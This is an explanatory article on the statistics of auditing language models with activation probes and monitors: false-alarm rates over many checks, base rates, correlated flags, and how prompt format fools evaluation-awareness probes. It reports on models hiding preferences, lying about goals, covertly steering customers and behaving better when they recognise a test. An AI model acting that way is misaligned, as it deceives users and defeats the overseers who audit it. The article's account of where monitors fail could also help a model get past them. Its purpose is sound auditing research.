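An error rate that is tolerable for one check may not be tolerable for a whole audit. If each of n independent checks has a false-positive rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one false positive rises with the number of checks. Gao's agent had up to ten attempts at each case, so a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of safe attempts could wrongly flag 40% of cases.

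The same problem arises when probes monitor agents that work in many steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues also use their probes to monitor agents for sabotage, scoring the agent after every tool call. If the false-positive rate were 1% per step and the steps were independent, an honest run of 50 steps would have a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

An auditor searching for a hidden preference doesn't know what it is, so they have to check many candidates. Suppose they test a model for 50 preferences, such as favouring one of 50 companies, with a 5% false-positive rate for each. If the model has none of them, the probe still has a 92% chance of flagging at least one, and will flag 2.5 on average. An auditor who reports only the flagged candidate will make a result that was almost certain to occur by chance look like a discovery.

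These percentages assume that the checks are independent. If they aren't, the chance of at least one false alarm could be anywhere between p and n × p, capped at 100%. For ten checks at 5%, that is between 5% and 50%. The low end occurs when the checks all fire on the same occasions, and the high end when no two ever fire together. The average number of false alarms is n × p whether or not the checks are independent.

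The usual correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 50 candidates, each check needs a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Establishing a rate that low takes at least 2,995 independent negatives. Reaching it also requires a much higher threshold, at which a probe with an AUROC of 0.957 would catch only 25% of real cases in the equal-width model.

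An auditor can avoid the first problem by treating the whole search as one test. The auditor runs all 50 checks on each of a set of clean models, records only the highest score from each model, and sets the threshold from those scores. Gao does something similar by calibrating on the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case. The auditor doesn't need to know how the checks are correlated, because the highest scores already reflect the correlations. This approach requires 59 independent clean models, which is still far more than any of the studies of hidden goals have used.

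An auditor who tries several layers, token positions and follow-up questions, then reports the combination with the clearest signal, has also run multiple tests. In Anthropic's sleeper-agent study, the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, which gives an idea of how high a score such a search can produce. The remedy is to make these choices on one dataset and run the final test once on another.

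Retesting a flagged candidate on new prompts also helps, but it removes only false alarms that arose by chance. If the probe fired because one company appeared often in the model's training data, it will probably fire again.

### Training on a handful of real cases

Auditors are likely to have many negative examples but very few confirmed examples of a concealed preference. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a probe can still learn anything useful from such data. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available.

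One of their two tasks was recognising spam emails, with up to 1,750 negatives. The other used MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict a fact it has shown it can state correctly, with up to 340 negatives. Neither task involved preferences. The researchers kept only examples where the model itself could give the right answer.

Using all the negatives usually worked better. The table gives the average gain for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Detection is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

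| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in detection, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Honesty under pressure | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
| Honesty under pressure | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

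The benefit didn't clearly extend to a new source of data. With few positives, the email-trained probes ranked text messages slightly better but caught fewer of them at the strict threshold, another case where AUROC didn't track detection. Testing on a new source is more relevant to hidden preferences, because an auditor's few confirmed examples will probably come from a different model or preference than the one being audited.

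Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way improved detection by about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the real examples. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance got worse, and the researchers suspect that the probes had begun to learn the language model's writing style. They point out that if a misaligned model were the only source of new examples of its own misalignment, nobody could easily check whether those examples were good.

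Tyagi and Heimersheim's results are encouraging about training a probe from very few positives, but measuring its detection rate is a separate problem. They tested their probes on sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives, which an auditor with three confirmed cases can't do. By the same reasoning as for false positives, if a probe catches all n independent held-out cases, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate is 0.05^(1/n). That is 37% for three cases and 74% for ten, but the auditor would need ten cases that weren't used in training.

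## How likely is a hidden preference once a probe fires?

On the Bird Labs model's enterprise tier, the axial probe flagged 94% of lies and 2% of honest denials. An auditor wants to know how likely a flagged denial is to be a lie, and that probability can be far below 94% when lies are rare.

Doctors also confuse a test's detection rate with the chance that a positive result is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a well-known example in which mammograms detect 80% of breast cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but physicians have mistakenly answered 80%.

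### From counts to odds

Suppose the probe scores 1,000 denials, of which 10 are lies. On average, the counts are:

| | Lies | Honest denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.4 | 19.8 | 29.2 |
| Not flagged | 0.6 | 970.2 | 970.8 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9.4 of the 29.2 flags are correct, so a flagged denial has a 32% chance of being a lie. This percentage is the probe's positive predictive value, or precision. Most flags are wrong because honest denials outnumber lies 99 to 1.

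Bayes' rule does the same calculation for any base rate π, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates:

positive predictive value = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

The rule is simpler in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (TPR / FPR)

The factor TPR / FPR is the likelihood ratio. For this probe it is 94 / 2 = 47, so odds of 1 to 99 become 47 to 99, which is again a probability of 32%.

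The table gives the chance that a flagged denial is a lie at four base rates, for three detectors.

| Base rate | 94% caught, 2% false alarms | 94% caught, 5% false alarms | 65% caught, 35% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 32% | 16% | 2% |
| 10% | 84% | 68% | 17% |
| 50% | 98% | 95% | 65% |

A threshold meant to flag 2% of honest denials could flag 5% of them on new replies, in which case the 5% column would apply. At a base rate of 1%, this halves the chance that a flagged reply is a lie. At a base rate of 50%, it makes little difference, so an experiment with equal numbers of lies and honest replies would hardly reveal the problem. AUROC wouldn't reveal the effect of the base rate either, because, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out, it doesn't depend on how common the positive cases are.

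The last column describes a detector that catches 65% of lies and flags 35% of honest denials. Its likelihood ratio is 1.9, so a flag raises a 10% chance to 17%. The best probe that Cooney and colleagues tested on trained lies had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65, but balanced accuracy doesn't determine the likelihood ratio. A probe that catches 32% of lies and flags 2% of honest denials also has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, but its likelihood ratio is 16, so a flag would raise a 10% chance to 64%.

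Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, applied Bayes' rule to language models that judge whether a reply contains a hidden intention, such as covertly promoting a product. When half of the replies were excessively cautious, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of them, and 82% of its flags were right. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 4.6, so at a base rate of 5%, only about 19% of its flags would be right.

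Their results also show that a detector can get worse overall while its flags become more trustworthy. When they told OpenAI's o3 model which kind of manipulation to look for, it caught 78% of cases with 10% false alarms. Without that description, it caught only 48%, but false alarms fell to 3%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell from 0.81 to 0.57 on a balanced test set. But its likelihood ratio roughly doubled, from 8 to 16, so at a base rate of 1% its flags would be right about 14% of the time instead of 7%. (These are averages over ten kinds of manipulation, so the ratios are approximate.)

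### The base rate of what?

These calculations are about single answers. An auditor usually wants to know whether a *model* has a hidden preference, and neither the base rate nor the error rates for single answers apply to that question.

Suppose an auditor asks 100 models about the same 50 possible goals, with one question per goal. One model has one of the goals and lies about it, and every other denial is honest. There are then three base rates:

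- Among answers, 1 in 5,000 is a lie, or 0.02%.
- Among models, 1 in 100 has a hidden goal, or 1%.
- Among the candidate goals, the affected model has 1 in 50, or 2%, and the other models have none.

At the 94% and 2% rates, the auditor should expect about one correct flag and 100 wrong ones, so less than 1% of flagged answers are lies.

The auditor might instead suspect any model with at least one flagged answer. If errors are independent, this rule catches the affected model 98% of the time, but it also flags 64% of the clean models. The likelihood ratio for models is then about 1.5, so a flag raises the chance that a model has a hidden goal from 1% to only 1.5%. Combining the 1% base rate for models with the likelihood ratio of 47 for answers would wrongly give 32%.

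The published rates also come from a single model. Estimating how likely a flagged model is to have a hidden goal would require knowing how often the probe flags models without one, but Hollinsworth and colleagues tested denials of hidden goals only on models that had them.

### What published figures exist

There appears to be no published estimate of how common hidden preferences are in released models, whether as a share of answers, models or candidate preferences. The available figures either measure something related or come from tests designed to provoke the behaviour.

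The closest figures come from OpenAI's report on GPT-5 (2025). OpenAI took conversations representative of real use and had a monitor read the model's written reasoning. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. These rates count flagged responses rather than confirmed cases. The monitor also looked for many kinds of deception, some of them minor. For example, a model might claim to have done work it hadn't done, which it can do without having a hidden preference.

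For GPT-5.5 (2026), OpenAI replayed recent internal coding work and had a monitor rate misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor rated 0.01% of cases 3 and none 4. These ratings cover a wider range of misbehaviour than hidden preferences, and they come only from one company's coding work.

Benchmarks produce much higher and less stable figures. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on two kinds of software task. GPT-5.5 responded deceptively in 2.5% of cases on one kind and 44.17% on the other, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 3.33% and 0%. A rate that varies this much with the task can't serve as a base rate for ordinary use.

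Srivastav and colleagues also tested three released models, using five prompts for each kind of manipulation. Every model produced at least one manipulative reply. But the researchers wrote the prompts to elicit such replies and say they were not trying to estimate how often these replies occur. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) instead look for real incidents in public sources, partly because behaviour in tests may not occur in real use. A collection of incidents can show that a behaviour occurs, but calculating its rate also requires the number of conversations without incidents.

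*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict a model's unethical actions, has no direct measure of the base rate, so it calculates precision using a rate of 8%, based on the share of user queries that are malicious. It acknowledges in a footnote that users' behaviour isn't the same as the model's and that 8% is only the closest available proxy.

### Arguing for a prior

Without a published base rate, an auditor has to argue for a prior, the probability assigned before running the probe. Cooney and colleagues divide evidence about a model's beliefs into evidence from its behaviour, its internals and its training. An auditor can use behaviour and training to estimate the prior, but not internals, because the probe already reads those and the auditor would count them twice.

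Training records can justify a high prior if they show that someone fine-tuned the model on examples designed to instil the preference, but they don't make the preference certain. Only seven of the 13 AuditBench models checked in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* passed (54%). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 81%.

A model's behaviour can raise a low prior. Suppose, as an invented example, that all models that covertly favour a provider recommend it in most comparisons, and that 5% of other models do too, perhaps because the provider really is good. Seeing a model do this multiplies the odds of a hidden preference by 20, which raises a 1% prior to about 17%. The auditor can't then count the same recommendations again as confirmation of the probe's result.

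Known incentives also affect the prior. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that one way to establish what a model believes is to remove a pressure that its training would lead it to respond to and see whether its answer changes. Researchers know of such a pressure on politically sensitive questions about China, which justifies a higher prior for false answers on those topics than for a preference for some arbitrary company. It doesn't determine an exact prior, though, and larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer politically motivated falsehoods than smaller ones.

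One auditor could reasonably start from a prior of 1% and another from 10%. If the probe catches 94% of lies and its false-positive rate is between 2% and 5%, the chance that a flagged denial is a lie is between 16% and 84%. An auditor should report that full range and the assumptions behind it. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, recommend a similar practice for deepfake detectors, calculating precision at an explicitly stated base rate.

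The prior also affects how much an auditor can trust a denial that the probe doesn't flag. Suppose the false-positive rate is 2% and the auditor wants to be at least 95% sure, the standard that Cooney and colleagues discuss, that such a denial is honest. The probe can then miss at most about 5% of lies if the prior probability of a lie is 50%, but up to about 46% if the prior is 10%.

### When the probe fires twice

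Suppose the auditor rewords the question and the probe fires again. If the errors on the two wordings are independent, the auditor can multiply by the likelihood ratio twice:

(1 / 99) × 47 × 47 ≈ 22

If the prior is 1%, a single flag is probably a false alarm, but two independent flags make a strong case for a hidden preference, with odds of 22 to 1, or a probability of 96%.

Repeated checks on a model are unlikely to be independent, because whatever caused the first false alarm, such as a company's prominence in the training data, will probably cause another. The strength of a second flag as evidence therefore depends on how much more often it follows a correct first flag than a false one. The table starts from the 32% chance after one flag and assumes that the second check catches 94% of the lies the first one caught.

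| Share of first false alarms that repeat | Chance of a lie after two flags |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 96% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 90% | 33% |

When 90% of false alarms repeat, the second flag adds one percentage point.

An auditor can measure the overlap in false alarms by running both checks on denials known to be honest. If each check flags 100 out of 5,000 and their errors are independent, both should flag about two of the same denials. If both flag the same 50, half of each check's false alarms are shared, and the second flag adds much less evidence than the first.

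Two different detectors' errors may not be independent. The axial probe and the model's answer probabilities both relied on the same follow-up question, so unusual wording in that question could cause errors in both. Their similar AUROCs don't show whether they make mistakes on the same replies.

Theoretical results about combining evidence can look more encouraging than they are. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags a person only after several attributes match. As the required number of matches rises, false positives fall so fast that nearly every flag becomes correct. But the model assumes coincidental matches follow a Poisson distribution, which is reasonable when they are roughly independent. A shared cause that produces many matches at once would break this assumption.

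### Estimating the base rate from the flags

If the probe's error rates are known, the number of flags can be used to estimate the base rate. The observed flag rate is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. If the probe flags 3% of denials, the estimate is (3 − 2) / (94 − 2), or about 1.1%.

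Small errors in the inputs can change this result a great deal:

| Assumption changed | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| False-positive rate is 1% | 2.2% |
| False-positive rate is 2.5% | 0.5% |
| False-positive rate is 3% | 0% |
| True-positive rate is 40% | 2.6% |

The 3% flag rate is also subject to chance. If it came from 30 flags in 1,000 denials, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 4%. The base rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.2%, even if the error rates were known exactly.

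For rare behaviour, the false-positive rate matters most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the relative error in an uncorrected count grows with the false-positive rate divided by the true base rate. At a true base rate of 1%, the Bird Labs probe would flag 2.9% of denials, nearly three times the true rate. According to the paper, correcting the count can also go wrong if researchers measured the error rates on conveniently chosen labelled examples, because a detector may behave differently in use.

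*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is much less stable for a weak detector, because it divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and that difference is small. For the Bird Labs probe, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimate by about 1.1 points. For a detector with 65% detection and 35% false alarms, the same error changes the estimate by 3.3 points.

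The formula can also give a negative estimate when the flag rate is below the assumed false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used this correction to estimate how often reviewers make similar points, sets negative estimates to zero. It also varies the error rates when calculating its intervals, since those rates came from only 70 positive and 94 negative examples. Treating them as exact would make the intervals too narrow.

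*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of customer-service-style agents that flagged nothing, and notes that no correction can recover the true rate from a count of zero. With a probe, a count of zero may still reveal a calibration problem. At a 2% false-positive rate, 1,000 honest denials should produce about 20 false alarms. If there are none, the assumed error rate almost certainly doesn't apply to these denials.

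OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 are hard to interpret without a false-positive rate. On a separate internal dataset, the monitor caught 84% of deceptive conversations, and 81% of its flags were correct. If half of that dataset was deceptive, the false-positive rate must have been about 20%. The rate must be much lower in real use, where the monitor flagged only 2.1% of responses. If the 84% detection rate carries over, at most 2.5% of responses were deceptive. The true share could be close to zero, because nearly all of the flags could be false alarms.

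### What each mistake costs

The probability that a flag is right doesn't determine what to do about it. Suppose a false accusation costs A and failing to act on a real hidden preference costs M. If p is the probability that the preference is real, accusing the model has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × A < p × M, or p > A / (A + M)

If a false accusation is four times as bad as a miss, the auditor should be at least 80% sure that a hidden preference exists before acting. If a miss is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. A single flag at a 1% base rate gives a probability of 32%, which falls between these thresholds, so two auditors could agree on the evidence and still act differently.

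A false positive can lead a developer to delay or retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it. Retraining against the probe could also make the probe unreliable. The harm from a miss grows with use. If steering is a risk on one prompt in 200, as in the earlier Bird Labs example, the model has about 5,000 opportunities to steer customers in a million prompts.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) measures the burden of false alarms in criminal justice by the number of defendants detained for each violent offence prevented. With a likelihood ratio of 4.3, this number is 2.1 at a base rate of 17.3% and 12.5 at 2%. The equivalent for the Bird Labs probe is the number of flags an auditor must investigate to find one lie, which is about 3 at a base rate of 1% and 22 at 0.1%. Investigating 22 flags may be acceptable if each investigation means running more prompts, but making 22 accusations to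 find one real case would not be.

So a flag should usually only start further inquiry. OpenAI monitors its own coding agents this way, and people mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4 for severity. At the 0.01% rate found for GPT-5.5, they would have about 100 transcripts to read out of a million.

A strict threshold for review can miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to see whether it would still catch that kind. Of the transcripts previously rated 3, the monitor still rated 95% at least 2, but it gave a 3 to fewer than half. Most unfamiliar misbehaviour would therefore miss the main human review, and OpenAI is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

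A single flag can justify stronger action when other evidence has already made the preference likely. If the prior probability of a lie is 50%, based on training records, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 47 raises it to 98%. Holding back a release would then be reasonable under most views of how the harm of a needless delay compares with that of a mistaken release, provided the auditor has reason to think the probe's error rates apply to that model.

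## Is the probe responding to the format of the prompt?

All of these calculations assume that the probe responds to the preference. If it responds to the layout of the prompt instead, its error rates hold only as long as layout and preference stay correlated. Suppose an auditor collects examples of a preference from multiple-choice questionnaires and neutral examples from chat logs. The resulting probe could have an AUROC near 1 even if it detects only whether the prompt is a multiple-choice question.

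The format of a prompt can mislead an auditor by changing the model's choices, which supply the probe's labels, and by changing the activations the probe reads. The strongest evidence about activations comes from probes for whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Probes for preferences have the same basic problem, though the size of the effect may differ.

### Format in the labels

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 opinion-survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. Although neither change alters what the question means, the models' answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same survey (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

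The models' answers still depended on the prompt's format when they were asked about values indirectly. The models also judged pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The prompts varied in four ways: whether the model compared the letters or rated each separately, whether it gave reasons first, how many points the scale had, and which role the model was given (hiring manager, applicant or career coach). Each change shifted the ratings on at least three of six cultural dimensions (p < 0.01).

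Rankings may be more robust than these results suggest. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) shuffled the answer options in a values survey and found that most models' scores stayed highly correlated, although their absolute level changed. A uniform shift doesn't matter for fitted utilities, because only the differences between them are meaningful. But it would undermine a claim about level, such as "this model rates Bird Labs above neutral".

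Whether the prompt lets the model decline to choose can matter even more. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives in different countries unequally, based on forced choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and GPT-4o still favoured some over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

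The researchers conclude that such answers are largely products of how the question is put. But the answers could also come from training, since a model trained to avoid offensive statements would choose the midpoint whether or not it leaned towards some countries. Option order is unlikely to explain the forced-choice ranking, because the researchers presented each pair in both orders. A leaning that appears only when the model has to choose is close to what an auditor means by a hidden preference. To find out whether it matters, the auditor would have to examine the model's behaviour, such as the advice it gives, which neither questionnaire measured.

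Gilg and colleagues also derived their utilities from forced choices. They randomised the order of the two tasks in each choice and repeated the measurement on 200 tasks with the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." added to the prompt. The new utilities correlated with the originals at 0.975, so this small change in wording had little effect. Adding a "no preference" option would be a harder test.

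### A probe that had learned the layout

A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and have looked for it by fitting probes to separate benchmark questions from everyday chat. But benchmark questions are also formatted differently from chat. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses four sets of prompts to separate a prompt's format from whether it is a test.

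| | Meant as a test | Meant as ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | Chat requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

DeepSeek-V3, a language model, sorted the chat requests by the kind of benchmark question they could become, set aside those that fitted none, and rewrote the rest in that form. For example, it could turn a question about why bread goes stale into a multiple-choice question with options A to D. Its instructions were to keep the user's intent and not to present the result as a test.

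Benchmark questions were also longer than chat requests, with a median of 248 characters compared with 113. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of chat requests from each band, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of each set that the layer-24 probes classified as tests.

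| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Free-form test lines | Chat requests | Chat requests in benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe in the top row looks almost perfect on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, the prompts researchers would normally test it on. But it misses every free-form test line, and it labels 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they are in benchmark layout. These are the errors a detector of benchmark layouts would make. The other layers gave much the same result.

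When DeepSeek rewrote the chat requests in a formal academic tone but left them free-form, the probe classified about 0% of them as tests, so rewriting alone doesn't explain why it classifies benchmark-style rewrites as tests. Some early benchmark-style rewrites contained answers that DeepSeek had filled in. The probe classified 55–70% of those rewrites as tests, and the share rose to 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers, so the answers had been reducing the measured effect of the format.

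This is very good evidence that putting a request into a benchmark template is enough to make the usual kind of probe classify it as a test. It doesn't show that the model has no representation of being tested, and Devbunova doesn't claim that.

### What the repaired probe may have learned

Training on all four sets cut the error on rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova interprets this as the probe learning the concept of a test. A simpler explanation is that it learned to detect ShareGPT's subject matter. Both sets of ordinary requests came from ShareGPT and the tests came from four other datasets, so such a probe could sort all four sets correctly. Devbunova measured the probe on a random fifth of the prompts, drawn from the same sources as the training data, so the measurement couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

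The result on the free-form tests is the most suspicious. The opening line of a dialogue usually contains nothing to suggest a test, yet the repaired probe classified 100% of these lines as tests. The probe may also have relied on length, which was matched only between the benchmark questions and the original chat requests. The dialogue lines were shorter than the chat requests, and the benchmark questions were slightly shorter than the rewritten requests, so the tests tended to be shorter in both layouts.

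Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing safety training. Neither probe classified any of them as a test. One would expect this if the repaired probe had learned to recognise particular datasets, but also if the model represents a bare harmful request as something a real user might send, in which case the probe was right.

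Testing the probe on a source left out of its training data would help to decide between these explanations. If a probe trained on benchmark questions and dialogue lines also recognised tests from a third, unrelated source, dataset recognition would be much less plausible. The 7.2% shows that suitable training data can stop a probe from relying on layout, but it is still unclear what the probe relies on instead.

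### Changing one framing and nothing else

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) avoids the problem of different sources by keeping the tasks byte-for-byte identical. Noël wrote six introductions that describe an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, then paired each evaluation introduction with each ordinary-use one, making 36 pairs. For each pair, the probe direction is the average activation under the evaluation introduction minus the average under the ordinary-use one.

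Each direction was then used to distinguish tests from ordinary use in 400 other labelled prompts. A model's score is the greatest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Other researchers had used similar scores to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and two studies had found opposite trends.

Noël could produce either trend by changing one introduction. Throughout the table, the evaluation framing describes the same supervised trial, with human overseers watching. The models are four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

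| Framing for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The smallest of the four models looks the least aware in the top row and the most aware in the bottom row. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for the other 15, and both published results fall within the range.

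A correlation over four points is normally too noisy to trust, so Noël split the 400 prompts in half at random and calculated the trend for each pair of framings separately on each half. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which implies a reliability of 0.874 for the full set. Each pair's trend is therefore fairly consistent, and the differences between trends come from the framings. The sign of the trend also varied with the framing in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

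The directions also varied with the pair of framings used to build them. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those built from different pairs averaged 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

A cosine of 0.37 is a large disagreement, but it is well above the roughly zero expected for unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the directions share a component. If this shared component accounts for all of the 0.37 and the rest of each direction is specific to its framing, a single direction has a cosine of about 0.61 with the shared component, and the average of nine directions has a cosine of about 0.92. An auditor who wants the shared component would therefore do better to average over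 framings.

Low cosines can also exaggerate the disagreement between probes. The probes that Gilg and colleagues fitted to seven personas averaged a cosine of only 0.09 with one another, but their predictions still correlated at about 0.44 with the other personas' utilities. The changes in the scores are therefore better evidence of a problem than the low cosines.

### Why more framings help and more items don't

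Collecting more test items, the usual remedy for a noisy score, would hardly help here. Consistent differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in Noël's scores. Much more came from models responding differently to the same framing.

Suppose the researcher tests every model with the same k framings and n blocks of items. The reliability of the comparison, which is 1 if the scores rank models perfectly and 0 if they contain no information about them, is

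reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

Here M is the variance from real differences between models. F is the variance from models responding differently to particular framings, I is the variance from models responding differently to particular items, and R is the remaining variance. Effects that a framing has on all models equally are left out because they can't change the models' order.

Working back from Noël's figures and setting M to 1, F is about 46, I about 3.4 and R about 4.6. The formula then gives:

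| Framings | Blocks of items | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4 + 4.6) = 0.018 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 / (1 + 46) = 0.021 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 / (1 + 5.1 + 0.85 + 0.13) = 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 1 / (1 + 0.85) = 0.54 |

More items reduce the terms divided by n, but only more framings can reduce the 46, which isn't divided by n. The directions show the same pattern. A single task recovered a framing's direction almost exactly, with a cosine of 0.9925. In one of the published studies, where the wording varied from item to item, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.138. More items help there, presumably because each one adds some new wording.

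A common standard for reliability is 0.80. With these four models, a researcher can't reach it by adding framings alone and would also have to add items. Noël estimates that about nine framings, rather than the usual one, would be enough if models really differ as much as published scores suggest, and that ten would be enough on OLMo-2, where the measured differences were larger.

The exact figures are uncertain because they come from four small models and framings that Noël wrote. Differences between models accounted for 3.2% of the variation on Qwen3 and 13.1% on OLMo-2. But in both families, the interaction between models and framings again accounted for more.

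Even a difference in the invisible characters at the ends of lines once reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results. Noël also tried 12 versions of the analysis that all fitted one published description but differed in details such as line endings and which tokens to average. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variation, more than any other factor.

Careful framing doesn't help if the test prompts still differ in format from the ordinary ones. Word counts alone separated the 400 prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, because the tests used words like "choice" and "would" while the ordinary requests used words like "write" and "message". Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.7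 at the best layer of each of the six models they tested, and they report that random directions didn't explain this. But their ordinary prompts came from chat logs and their tests from MASK, an honesty benchmark, so the probe could have been responding to some other difference between those sources.

### What carries over to preferences

No published experiment appears to vary format and content independently for a preference probe. There is still reason to expect a problem, because any probe can use the layout of the prompt to fit the labels when the two are correlated.

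Gilg and colleagues ran the closest tests. Their probes read one task at a time, without the two-option layout used to produce the labels. But the tasks came from five collections, and a competition maths problem doesn't look much like a message to ChatGPT. They refitted the probe five times, leaving out a different collection each time. The new directions had cosine similarities of between 0.705 and 0.959 with the original direction. The lowest value came from leaving out Alpaca, a set of simple instructions.

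These directions are much more stable than Noël's, but each refitted probe used only collections that the original also used. The test also measures only how far the direction moves, not how well the probe predicts preferences among tasks in an unfamiliar format. Putting the *same* task into several layouts would test that directly.

They also changed one aspect of the layout when steering Gemma, moving the evil persona's instructions from the message containing the tasks to an earlier message. Steering could then move the chance of choosing a task between 10% and 90%, compared with between 6% and 94% before the change. So the vector's influence on choices doesn't depend much on where those instructions appear, at least for this one persona and model.

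The lie probes from Cooney and colleagues and from Hollinsworth and colleagues look more vulnerable to format effects, because each relies on a follow-up question with fixed wording. Noël's results are a good reason to try several wordings, especially when an auditor compares models to decide which one has a hidden preference. When the auditor compares replies from one model, a shift that the wording causes equally in every reply's score doesn't change their ranking, although the threshold may no longer fit.

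Preferences are easier to study than evaluation awareness in one respect, because the auditor can count what the model chooses in each format and compare the probe's readings with those counts. With evaluation awareness, a model could reasonably represent a private chat and an agent's half-finished job differently, since they are different situations, and no independent measurement shows which framing is right.

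### A crossed test for the Bird Labs model

Suppose an auditor wants a probe that fires when the Bird Labs model is about to steer a customer. The relevant prompts are enterprise customers' questions about where to rent GPUs. For neutral prompts, the same customers ask which office-cleaning company to hire, because the model has no planted favourite among cleaning companies. The auditor writes every question both as an ordinary chat message and as a multiple-choice question, which gives four sets of prompts.

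| Prompt | A probe that reads layout | A probe that reads the preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPU question, multiple choice | High | High |
| GPU question, chat | Low | High |
| Cleaning question, multiple choice | High | Low |
| Cleaning question, chat | Low | Low |

If the auditor had only the top and bottom rows, the two probes would look the same. The middle rows tell them apart.

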